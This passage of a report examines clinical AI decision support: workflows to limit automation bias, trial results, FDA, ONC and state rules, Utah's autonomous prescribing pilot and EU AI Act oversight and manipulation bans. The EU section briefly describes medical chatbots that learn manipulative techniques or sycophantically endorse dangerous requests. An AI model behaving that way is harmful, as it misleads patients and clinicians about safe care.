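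A light based on three models needs three extra queries for every recommendation, which adds cost and delay and may send patient data to more companies. It can also warn too often. If half of the tool's good advice comes with a red or orange light, doctors will either discard good advice or stop noticing the colours. The hospital should therefore track how often each colour appears and how often the advice shown with it is correct.

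### Deciding before or after the AI

In a decide-first workflow, clinicians record their own judgement before they see the tool's. This is meant to prevent anchoring and to show when clinicians change their minds. In Pesapane's mammography experiment, radiologists followed the tool's wrong grades almost as often when they had made their own reading first as when they had not, so the order alone may reduce over-reliance less than its supporters hope.

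*From tool to teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports the main trial with a language model. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six vignettes. The AI was a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. One group of 27 saw its analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its response and then had to revise or keep their answers. In both workflows, the system could also produce a table that compared the doctor's diagnoses with its own, marked the agreements and disagreements, and included a critique of each one.

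| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| Doctors who answered before seeing the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point difference between the workflows could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference under about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, which affect the patient most, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher than those in the other workflow (1.1 to 16).

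The trial did not test whether deciding first protects doctors from bad advice, so this result is not evidence against using it for that purpose. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored 12 points higher than the unaided doctors. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that makes doctors rely on it more will raise their scores. A trial that planted errors in both workflows could show whether doctors who had already committed to an answer were better at resisting bad advice.

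The 7-point gain in the decide-first group needs some caution too. The score without AI came from the same doctors' first answers, so they had more time for their second answers. A second look without AI might also have improved some of them. On the diagnosis and next steps, which together were worth four points, scores rose in 52 cases, by at least two points in 29 of them. Scores fell in 12 cases, by one point in 11 of them.

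Everett and colleagues also found a weakness in the decide-first design. Because the doctors pasted in their own answers with the case, the model's analysis, which was meant to be independent, shifted towards those answers. It contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 14 of 29 sampled cases, compared with 1 of 29 when the AI went first. Instructing the model to disregard the doctor's answers did not fully prevent this. Hospitals can avoid the problem by having the software produce and store its analysis from the case alone, then reveal it once the doctor has answered, so that neither opinion can influence the other.

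Deciding before seeing the AI's answer added an average of 57 seconds per case, or 92 seconds among doctors who followed the instructions. Over 20 similar patients, that is 20 to 30 minutes. Even with a researcher running the session, six of the 43 doctors failed to follow the instructions at least once, for example by pasting in the case without their own answer. More doctors would skip this step on a busy ward. Signs that they are skipping it include first answers that are blank, vague or the same for every patient, and first answers recorded seconds before the doctor opens the AI's.

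Another argument for letting the AI go first comes from earlier research on diagnostic software, cited in the radiology experiment on explanation formats. Suggestions improved accuracy when they came before doctors had formed a hypothesis but made little difference afterwards, perhaps because doctors were by then less open to them. A compromise is to ask the doctor for a quick list of possible diagnoses before showing the AI's suggestion. This takes less time than a full answer and doesn't commit the doctor to one diagnosis.

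### Tools that stay silent when unsure

A tool can withhold its advice on cases where it is unreliable, instead of grading its confidence. *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* describes a way to do this for software that gives each scan a risk score. The AI can reliably identify disease in cases with very high scores and reliably rule it out in cases with very low scores. The cases in between form a "gray zone", which the hospital can leave to its radiologists. A stricter standard of reliability makes the gray zone larger.

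The analysis compared two AI products cleared by the US regulator with radiologists' readings of the same cases. The radiologists were least accurate on the cases where the AI was most certain that risk was low, because they often called healthy patients suspicious. Doctors who overruled the AI on those cases would mostly add false alarms. This supports showing the AI's result when it is certain, as well as withholding it when it is not. However, the AI and the radiologists read the cases separately, so the analysis does not show what radiologists would do with a tool that withheld uncertain results.

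The reliability of a zone also depends on the cases used to draw it. If the software missed no disease in 300 low-risk cases, the true rate of missed disease could still be as high as 1%. The boundaries can go out of date when the hospital buys a new scanner or starts to see different patients. This shows up first as a growing gray zone and later as errors inside the supposedly reliable zones.

A tool that withholds its advice should display a plain message such as "No assessment: read this scan unaided", because clinicians tend to take a blank screen for a normal result. Radiologists also have to stay in practice for the cases that the tool does not assess, which will tend to be the hard ones.

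### Written reasons for accepting or overriding

Many prescribing systems already ask doctors for a reason when they override an alert. In theory, a person who has to write down a reason must first look for one, and people check more carefully when they expect to answer for a decision. The older accountability research that Goddard reviewed gives this some support. The Everett trial used a lighter version of the idea by requiring doctors to choose between revising and keeping their answer, but it did not test that step separately.

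If doctors must justify overriding the tool but can accept its advice with one click, agreeing is easier, which may increase over-reliance. Asking for a reason only when they accept makes overriding easier and may reduce over-reliance. In the Kenyan clinics, where failing to act on sound warnings was by far the more common error, it would be sensible to require a reason for overriding a red alert. A tool that often gives plausible but wrong diagnoses should instead ask for a reason when doctors accept its advice, preferably through a question that the AI's own text does not answer, such as "Which finding fits this diagnosis least well?"

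If giving a reason takes 20 seconds and a doctor does it 60 times a day, the requirement takes 20 minutes a day. Doctors will soon find the fastest way to complete it. If the reason box is full of single letters, or one menu option accounts for nearly every entry, doctors are completing the step without thinking about it. It makes more sense to ask for reasons only where an error would do serious harm, and to have someone read them.

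### Doctors who stop opening the tool

All of these steps make a tool slower to use, and doctors can respond by not using it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week trial of SHAKED, a decision support system built on several language models, in a busy emergency department. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate. Yet use fell from 68% to 30% over the study, and the odds that a doctor would open the tool fell by 28% with each further hour on shift (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%).

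A doctor with a 60% chance of opening the tool at the start of a shift would have a 29% chance after four hours and a 10% chance after eight. This decline is a problem for emergency departments because tired doctors are probably the ones who most need a second check.

Yesil attributes the whole decline to fatigue, but tiredness within a shift does not explain why doctors used the tool less in the last week than in the first. The novelty may have worn off, or they may have learned which patients it was useful for. The odds of their using it were about three times as high when a case involved a radiology consultation, so some of the decline may have been good judgement. The trial compared 1,138 patients in two units, one with the tool and one without, and the average stay was 4.9 hours in both.

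One remedy is to make the tool run automatically, as the redesigned tool did in the Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues. That tool cost about four US cents per patient, and the typical consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without it. But automatic display does not ensure that clinicians act on the advice. They often failed to act fully on red alerts, although the expert panel judged 918 of the 1,000 recommendations it reviewed to be safe and appropriate. Automatic display also shows the tool's wrong advice to doctors who would never have asked for it, some of them tired at the end of a shift.

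Hospitals should record separately how often doctors open a tool and how often they follow its correct advice, and break both down by hour of shift. If doctors rarely open the tool, it should take fewer clicks to use or cover a narrower set of cases. If they open it but reject correct advice, the cause may be too many false alarms, poor evidence on the screen or a fear of blame. Johns Hopkins Medicine cites research in which people held physicians more liable than hospitals, vendors or regulators for bad outcomes involving AI. This gives doctors a reason to keep to their own judgement even when the tool is better.

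### Matching the arrangement to the task

No single workflow suits every task, because the right amount of human correction depends on whether the clinician or the AI is more accurate. *Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models*, a summary of an article by Rodman and Zwaan (2026), argues for evaluating where a language model fits in clinical work and whether doctor and model together do better than the doctor alone. That comparison is necessary, but it can hide a loss in performance relative to the model alone. In the Everett trial, both groups of doctors with AI outperformed the unaided doctors, but neither outperformed the AI alone.

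Suppose an AI is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, and doctors who review all of them correct 20 of its 50 errors (40%) but also overturn 38 of its 950 right answers (4%). The review then leaves 18 more patients with a wrong answer than the AI alone would. It is still worthwhile if the errors doctors catch are, on average, more than 1.9 times as harmful as the ones they introduce. Otherwise the hospital would do better to have them review fewer cases.

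Comparing the accuracy of the doctors, the AI and the two together points to four possible arrangements.

| Arrangement | Where it fits | Failure to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor decides and the AI stays off unless asked | The AI is less accurate, or the decision depends on things it cannot observe, such as an examination | Doctors consult it anyway, outside the approved system |
| The doctor decides first, then sees a stored AI analysis | Doctor and AI are about equally accurate and make different mistakes | Token first answers |
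| The AI goes first and the doctor reviews its output | The AI is usually better, and the doctor can check its errors quickly | Approval within seconds, missed omissions |
| The AI's result stands within tested limits, and doctors take the other cases and check a sample | The AI is clearly better at a narrow task, and routine correction lowers accuracy | Changes in patients or equipment that move cases outside the limits |

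One tool may need different workflows for different patients. With software that reads scans, a clinic could accept the result without review for the lowest-risk group, have clinicians record their own reading before they see the result in uncertain cases, and turn the software off for patients unlike those it was tested on. MASAI, the Swedish screening trial, reduced human review of low-risk mammograms without removing it, by having one radiologist read them instead of two.

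The last arrangement needs much stronger evidence than the others, since nobody looks at most of the results, and in some places the law may not allow it. A high score on vignettes is not enough, because in a vignette someone has already taken the history, examined the patient and chosen which findings to write down. Everett and colleagues did not test any of that work. Doctors also need to check a large sample of the results. If the AI is wrong in 1% of the cases it handles alone, a doctor who checks 100 of them at random has a 37% chance of finding no errors.

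## United States rules on which tools are reviewed before sale

A hospital cannot assume that anyone outside the company that makes a clinical AI tool has checked it before it goes on sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that helps to diagnose or treat disease, and many devices need its clearance or approval before sale. But in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a device, provided that clinicians can check its advice for themselves.

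### The four criteria

Software is exempt only if it meets all four of the law's criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies them, mostly through examples.

| The software must be intended to | Example that meets the criterion | Example that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Work without analysing a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device or a pattern from a monitor | Uses a radiologist's written report | Marks abnormalities on a scan |
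| 2. Display, analyse or print medical information | Uses a single blood glucose result | Uses readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
| 3. Support or provide recommendations to a health professional | Lists drug options for a patient with asthma | Calculates an insulin dose for a patient to take |
| 4. Let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations | Shows how a patient's data match a treatment guideline | Suggests follow-up without showing which facts led to it |

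Most of the imaging tools discussed earlier fail the first criterion and are therefore devices. Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, for example, is a device however good its explanations are. Software that advises patients fails the third criterion, so it is also a device, although FDA has separate policies of not enforcing device requirements for some low-risk products.

The guidance is not itself law. It tells developers how FDA reads the statute and which products the agency plans to pursue.

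### What a clinician must be able to review

Under the fourth criterion, clinicians should not have to rely primarily on the software's recommendation when making decisions about a patient. To meet it, FDA recommends that developers state what the software is for, who should use it and on which patients. They should also list the information the software needs and describe in plain language how they built and tested it, including the data they used and the results of any clinical studies. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and point out gaps, such as a missing laboratory result.

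In two of FDA's examples, this disclosure determines whether a tool is exempt. Both tools search a database of clinical studies for the patient's diagnosis and demographics, then rank approved treatments. The cancer tool is exempt because it provides the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The depression tool is a device because it does not provide the full reports or identify the best matches, even though its ranking could be just as accurate.

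A tool trained on a large dataset can still be a device if its developer discloses too little about it. FDA describes a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It is a device because its developer does not tell clinicians enough about the inputs, the mix of patients in those cases or the factors behind each suggestion.

A language model can easily list the facts it used and cite a guideline. It is harder to show that its written explanation reflects how it reached the answer, or that the data behind a general-purpose model resemble a particular hospital's patients. The guidance does not say how such a product could pass, and mentions AI only in a list of methods that a developer might describe. Covington points out that this leaves developers of chatbots for clinicians unsure how FDA will treat their products.

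FDA has also loosened what it asks for. In 2022 it wanted a summary of the software's logic or methods. It now accepts a summary of the "general approach", at a level of detail that suits the user, and warns against information overload. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome this in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) because the earlier requirements had seemed almost impossible to meet. A short summary may well be more useful to a doctor with a patient waiting, but a hospital committee deciding whether to buy the tool needs a longer one.

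### Automation bias in the 2022 and 2026 guidance

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) used automation bias as a reason to regulate more tools. FDA argued that people are more likely to accept software's output without considering other information when it gives a single answer instead of a list of options, and that urgency increases the bias by leaving no time to check. Software therefore failed the third criterion if it gave a specific diagnosis or treatment, calculated a patient's risk of a particular disease or supported a time-critical decision.

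FDA replaced this guidance on 6 January 2026 without first inviting public comment, and reissued the new version with a small correction on 29 January. In September 2026, FDA still listed the January 2026 guidance as final.

Law firms disagree about whether FDA removed its reasoning on automation bias or moved it. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) says FDA removed automation bias and time pressure as factors, which would let more software escape regulation. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* says FDA moved automation bias to the fourth criterion, and Gonzalez and Newberger agree. Covington says FDA's overall approach to time-critical tools has not changed.

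The reissued guidance supports the view that FDA moved most of its reasoning about automation bias from the third criterion to the fourth. As Sheppard Mullin says, the guidance no longer discusses the bias under the third criterion. But under the fourth, FDA still defines the bias, says that urgency increases it, and considers both time pressure and the level of automation. Software must meet all four criteria to avoid being classed as a device, so a tool for urgent decisions remains a device.

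In its 29 January correction, FDA also deleted a leftover statement that time-critical software fails the third criterion. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) had suggested that the statement might be an oversight. But the reissue still includes examples in which urgent tools fail "Criterion 3 or 4".

FDA dropped the argument that a single answer encourages more automation bias than a list. Software that gives a specific diagnosis or treatment still officially fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules, a policy known as enforcement discretion. Cooley describes such software as non-device, but it legally remains a device, and FDA could withdraw its discretion.

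FDA now also allows some risk scores to be sold without its review. These include a tool that predicts heart disease from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, and one that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. A tool that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours does need review. FDA does not specify a cutoff between one day and 90 days.

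FDA was probably right to drop its argument about single answers. In the experiment on GPT-4's output formats, radiologists followed more wrong diagnoses when the model gave a ranked list than when it gave a single answer. This is only one experiment, but it suggests that requiring a list could have increased the automation bias that FDA wanted to prevent.

The evidence about urgency is also thin. Cooley criticises FDA for relying on a single aeronautics paper from 2004. The time limit in the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues had mixed effects. But FDA's conclusion does not depend entirely on automation bias, because even an unbiased doctor with two minutes to act cannot read the studies behind a recommendation.

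### Three invented tools

The examples in the guidance make it possible to classify three invented tools with reasonable confidence.

| Tool | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm that warns of sepsis | Device | Device |
| Assistant that matches patients with high blood pressure to a guideline | Exempt if clinicians can review the basis | Exempt if clinicians can review the basis |
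| Language model that names one antibiotic | Device | Still a device, but FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is appropriate and the model meets the other criteria |

The sepsis alarm is almost identical to one of FDA's examples. It gives a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision, so a clear explanation on the screen would not exempt it. If it analysed hourly heart-rate readings, it would also fail the first criterion, because FDA treats those readings as a pattern.

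Suppose the guideline assistant reads the record of a 58-year-old with high blood pressure and diabetes. The assistant shows the current guideline with its date, the patient details that match it, the recommended drug options and a note that the record has no recent kidney test. A doctor can check each step, and the decision is not urgent. If the assistant showed only the drug options, it would probably fail the fourth criterion.

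The language model is the hardest to classify. Suppose it reads a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics, then names one approved drug. FDA gives nearly the same example of software it does not intend to regulate. However, the policy covers a single recommendation only when no other option is "clinically appropriate", and many infections can be treated with any of several antibiotics. Covington notes that FDA does not define the term, so developers must first decide for themselves whether their product qualifies. A sponsor also has the most room to influence the choice when several drugs are acceptable, as the experiment with drug adverts showed.

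A general-purpose model can answer a routine question about antibiotics and then an urgent one about a stroke. FDA would treat the urgent function as a device even if the routine one is exempt. But the criteria depend on the developer's intended use, so a label that limits the product to non-urgent questions might keep it exempt even if doctors ignore the label. A hospital should therefore ask which uses the vendor considers exempt and compare them with the questions its doctors ask.

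### Less regulation and more useful tools

The main practical argument for the 2026 change is that the old policy could make software worse. Covington argues that the policy seemed to require developers to list several options even when only one was appropriate. Adding an inferior drug just to make a list does not protect a patient. According to National Law Review, former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb and others also worried that developers would limit their products to avoid the cost and uncertainty of device regulation.

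Critics also objected to the guidance on legal grounds. Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2022) objected that Congress had not made automation bias a reason to deny the exemption. King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* called FDA's added tests inconsistent with the wording of the statute. The CDS Coalition, an industry group, petitioned FDA in February 2023 to rescind the guidance, National Law Review reports. The two law firms advise companies that FDA regulates, but the statute does not in fact mention automation bias or urgency.

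A delay in selling a good tool can also harm patients, because a tool that never reaches a clinic cannot help anyone.

The main objection is that the fourth criterion requires only that clinicians be able to review a recommendation, not evidence that they do. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, students usually followed incorrect alerts even though they could easily have checked them.

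Showing the basis for a recommendation may even make wrong advice more persuasive, as supporting citations seemed to do in the experiment described earlier. FDA wants developers to provide this kind of information, such as a source that a doctor can open.

Gonzalez and Newberger think FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but they also question whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety. They worry about software that produces risk scores and likely diagnoses but that nobody has properly validated.

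FDA review would not automatically prevent over-reliance. LaRocco, Tan and colleagues say in *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) that the agency's 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices relies on descriptions of the model, results for subgroups of patients and overall accuracy. None of these shows how often clinicians catch the model's errors.

FDA says that developers may "in some cases" need usability testing to determine whether their product meets the fourth criterion. It could more often ask for a test with seeded errors, which would show whether clinicians who can review a recommendation actually do so. By the earlier estimate, such a test needs only about 19 clinicians, a small burden for a company that wants to sell a tool to hundreds of hospitals.

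### Transparency rules for health records

A separate federal rule has required vendors to give users information about predictive tools in electronic health records, whether or not FDA reviewed the tools. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the standards for certifying record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes.

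Since January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool has had to make 31 "source attributes" available, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). They include who built and funded the tool, the patients it is meant for, its known risks, its training data and how well it performs. People often call this information a model card. The requirement did not apply to a chatbot that a doctor opened separately in a web browser.

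Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that ONC's final rule of 26 October 2026 eliminates the model cards. The whole rule, which also removes 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria, is projected to save $1.55 billion. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, notes that the agency retreated from much of the overhaul it had proposed in December 2025 but still eliminated the model cards.

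According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the rule takes effect on 27 December 2026, 60 days after its publication on 28 October. A few provisions start on 1 January 2027. The old requirement is therefore still formally in force in early December, but a hospital choosing a tool now should not rely on it.

ONC argues that developers will have more time to meet providers' specific needs. But hospitals will have to ask for information that vendors previously had to supply. A large hospital system can insist on it in a contract, while a small clinic may have to accept what the vendor offers.

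FDA's recommendations for the fourth criterion cover some of the same information, including intended patients, training data and test results. But they do not include who paid for the tool, which would have been the most useful thing to know about Practice Fusion's pain alert. The guidance also explicitly does not address the labelling rules for decision support that drug companies distribute. The anti-kickback law still applies to secret payments, but it punishes them only afterwards, so it does not warn the buyer.

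### State laws on disclosure and review

Several states regulate how clinicians use AI, regardless of what FDA decides about its sale. Under California's AB 3030, which took effect in January 2025, hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to produce messages about a patient's clinical information must state in each message that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. Messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed are exempt.

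Texas's SB 1188, which took effect in September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients and to review the records the AI creates. In August 2025, Illinois barred AI from making independent therapeutic decisions in mental health care and required a licensed professional to review and approve any treatment plan it produces.

These laws require a review but do not require anyone to check that it works. California's exemption gives a busy clinic a reason to make the review quick. A doctor might approve 40 AI-drafted messages in ten minutes, or one every 15 seconds. If that counts as reading and reviewing them, the clinic does not have to tell any of the 40 patients that AI wrote the message, and their protection depends on a check that automation bias can easily weaken. If disclosure were required even after a review, patients would know that AI wrote the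 message, though this might slightly reduce their trust in their doctors.

State rules may also change quickly. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with national policy, so a hospital should confirm that a law still applies before building a procedure around it.

### Prescribing without a clinician

The four criteria assume that a clinician makes the final decision, but some lawmakers want to let AI prescribe on its own. H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let an authorised AI system qualify as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs. LaRocco and colleagues describe it as the first legislation on the subject. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

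Without waiting for Congress, Utah began a pilot with the company Doctronic in which an AI system processes renewals of 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) says that state and federal laws do not technically allow this, but Utah waived the requirements and FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. Constantin's *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (2026) says that Utah was the first state to let a chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor, and that its medical board wanted the pilot halted.

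Utah expanded its programme instead. In October, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported that the programme would include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. The new pilots do not necessarily let AI prescribe on its own.

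FDA intends to regulate a sepsis alarm as a device even though a doctor must act on it, yet a chatbot that renews a prescription with no doctor involved can go ahead. LaRocco and colleagues say that FDA has not cleared any autonomous prescribing service. Utah's pilot therefore depends on the agency choosing not to act, rather than on any finding that the system is safe.

Little published evidence fills the gap. LaRocco and colleagues cite a 2023 review of AI for medication in primary care that found no studies of highly autonomous systems. They know of only one published prospective trial of autonomous prescribing, in which an algorithm prescribed an immune-suppressing drug and physicians could veto its prescriptions.

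Renewals are a sensible place to start because a clinician has already chosen the drug, but something may have changed since then. A woman might ask to renew a blood-pressure drug that is unsafe in pregnancy without mentioning that she is now pregnant. Utah's outside evaluators will need to look specifically for such cases. If one request in 200 should be refused, a system that approved every request would still be right 99.5% of the time, and 2,000 renewals would include only about ten that should be refused. Testing with simulated patients whose requests should be refused would reveal the problem much faster.

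Clinicians are sceptical of autonomous prescribing by AI. LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 US prescribers, three-quarters of them physicians, and no more than about 5% supported it for new prescriptions or for refills of high-risk drugs. Support was highest for refills of low-risk drugs, at 23.5% for patients without complex medical problems and 14% for those with them. The researchers recruited respondents through email lists, so these percentages may not represent the whole profession. Prescribers also have an interest in keeping prescribing as their own work, and their opinions are not evidence of how often the AI makes mistakes.

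Most prescribers in the survey would not permit autonomous prescribing unless the system stopped and passed the case to a clinician when its confidence was low. They also wanted its output to depend on why it was uncertain. They preferred a summary of the options when the evidence supported several treatments, and leaned towards no recommendation when the model had data on too few similar patients. Withholding a recommendation would also prevent the clinician from following an unreliable one.

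## European rules on human oversight and manipulation

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 mentions automation bias by name, unlike the US statute on decision support software. The Act also bans some manipulative AI. The ban already applies, but the rules on human oversight will not apply to AI in medical devices until August 2028.

### How the AI Act treats medical devices

Clinical AI tools in the EU can fall under two laws at once. The older, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, covers software that its maker intends for a medical purpose. Under its Rule 11, software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs at least to class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk classes. It belongs to class III, the highest, if those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, the maker needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent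 organisation that a national authority has approved to assess devices.

The AI Act builds on this system. It treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs a notified body's assessment. The European Commission's guidance, *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), explains how the two laws apply together. According to OpenRegulatory's summary, *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), the AI Act does not change a device's class, and makers can add the Act's requirements to the quality system and technical file they already keep for the device rules.

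The EU therefore reviews some software that the United States exempts. Suppose a tool uses machine learning to match patients with high blood pressure to a treatment guideline. The FDA would not treat it as a device if clinicians could review the basis for its advice. In the EU, the tool would normally need a notified body's certificate even if they could, and so would count as high-risk.

General-purpose chatbots are different because both laws depend on the maker's intended purpose. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that this purpose includes what the maker writes in its instructions and sales materials. A company that sells a chatbot for general office work does not become a medical device maker just because doctors ask the chatbot about antibiotics.

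A hospital that turns such a chatbot into a diagnostic tool may legally become the tool's maker and take on all of a maker's duties. The original developer must then share its documentation and the model's known failures, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Many developers will probably rule out such uses, and the hospital would then have to meet its duties without their help.

### The duties of makers and hospitals

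Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the maker must enable the people in charge of oversight to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
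- interrupt the system safely.

The maker of a mammography tool might meet the first requirement by listing the kinds of breast tissue in which the software most often misses cancer, and the fourth by letting radiologists dismiss any mark it makes.

The Act describes automation bias as a tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output. It gives particular attention to systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, which include nearly all clinical decision support. A scan that the system leaves unmarked is presumably an output too, but a manufacturer that thinks only of wrong recommendations could overlook omission errors, in which clinicians miss something because the system didn't flag it.

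Hospitals are "deployers" under the Act, and the European Commission's *Article 26* lists their duties.

| | Maker | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Builds measures into the system, or identifies measures for the hospital to adopt | Assigns oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| Automation bias | Enables those people to remain aware of it | Has no separate duty that mentions it |
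| Daily use | Collects and analyses experience from users | Follows the instructions, monitors the system and checks that any input data it controls suit the purpose |
| Records | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Possible danger to patients | Corrects, disables or recalls the system | Suspends use, and informs the maker or distributor and the authorities |

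Hospitals can organise their own resources when they carry out the maker's oversight measures. A hospital could assign a well-qualified radiologist to oversight but schedule too many scans for anyone to check properly. The word "support" in the Act might require the hospital to allow enough time, but the Act does not specify how much.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that by focusing on makers, the law does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. The maker of a clinical AI system has to make it possible for doctors to be aware of the bias, but does not control staffing, interruptions or whether doctors form their own opinion before consulting the AI. The hospital controls all of these, but its list of duties does not mention the bias.

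Patients do not always have a right to know about an AI tool used in their care. Article 26 requires hospitals to tell people about a high-risk system that helps make decisions about them only if the system is listed in Annex III of the Act. That list includes software for emergency triage but not software for reading mammograms.

### What would satisfy Article 14

A maker could argue that it enables awareness of automation bias with a paragraph in the manual, a short video and a line on the screen saying that the software makes mistakes. The students in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues had received much the same warning, so they were aware of the problem in the sense the article seems to require, but they still followed most of the wrong alerts.

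A regulator could demand more by relying on Article 14's opening requirement, that people can oversee the system effectively. Oversight is hardly effective if clinicians follow most of the system's wrong outputs, but the article sets no limit on the errors they may accept. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) calls it an open challenge to define when oversight is effective or when an overseer recognises automation bias, and says tests of compliance are likely to be complex.

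Article 9, on risk management, comes closest to requiring a number. Makers must test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds that they set in advance to suit the system's purpose. A maker could set a maximum false acceptance rate, but it could instead set thresholds only for the software's own accuracy.

A maker could provide convincing evidence that its oversight measure works by testing clinicians with and without it, using cases in which some of the tool's outputs are deliberately wrong. Suppose that, without the measure, clinicians follow 45% of wrong outputs and reject 5% of correct ones. With it, they follow 30% and reject 6%. If the tool is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, the measure prevents 15 wrong decisions and causes 9. If clinicians using the measure rejected 7% of correct outputs instead, it would cause 18 wrong decisions and do slightly more harm than good.

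This is one reason not to set a simple legal limit on how many AI errors clinicians accept, since makers could meet it by making clinicians distrustful or by testing with obvious errors. Article 14 also applies to AI for hiring and marking exams, so no single figure would suit all its uses. A duty to run such a test and publish the results would avoid these objections, but the Act does not explicitly include one.

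Technical standards could fill the gap, but they are late. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has a guide to Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*. However, following national guidance does not give a maker the legal presumption of compliance that comes with following a harmonised European standard.

### The ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) prohibits certain manipulative and deceptive AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide the ban into four conditions, and a system breaks it only if it meets all of them:

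1. Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The result causes significant harm to those people or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

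The ban can apply even if nobody intends the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". One example in the guidelines is a system that learns manipulative techniques from its training data or because human feedback rewards them during training. If the manipulation is incidental, the system falls outside the ban as long as the developer has taken suitable precautions. This could matter for sycophancy, because a developer that knows its medical chatbot endorses dangerous requests and does nothing about it would struggle to call the behaviour incidental.

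Similarly, under the guidelines, a model that occasionally produces false information is not normally using a deceptive technique, particularly if its maker has warned users and added safeguards. This applies only if the system is not meant for, or used in, sensitive areas such as health, so makers of clinical chatbots cannot rely on it.

The Act does not define significant harm. Under the guidelines, significance depends on how severe and lasting the harm is, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. A serious effect on someone's health qualifies, while temporary discomfort usually does not. Even when many people are affected, the effect on individuals must be significant, so trivial harm to each of a million patients would probably not be enough.

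Article 5(1)(b) separately protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. It does not require proof that the system impaired their ability to make an informed decision, but it has the same harm threshold. The list does not include illness, although some illnesses count as disabilities.

The European Commission's *Recital 29*, part of the Act's introductory explanation, says that the bans should not affect medical treatment, such as psychological treatment or physical rehabilitation, if it follows the applicable law and medical standards, for example on explicit consent. The guidelines would allow subliminal techniques in therapy on these terms. *Prohibitions on manipulation and persuasion* warns that companies could define therapy too broadly, perhaps by adding therapeutic claims to their terms of service. The recital gives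 them little support, because an app described as therapeutic must still meet medical standards. The recital also says that ordinary lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation.

The EU AI Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The page also says that the Commission's guidelines on the bans are not binding, though *AI Therapy under the EU AI Act* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) adds that the Commission itself must follow them unless it can justify a departure. Fines for breaking the bans can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

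### A sponsored alert and a chatbot that applies pressure

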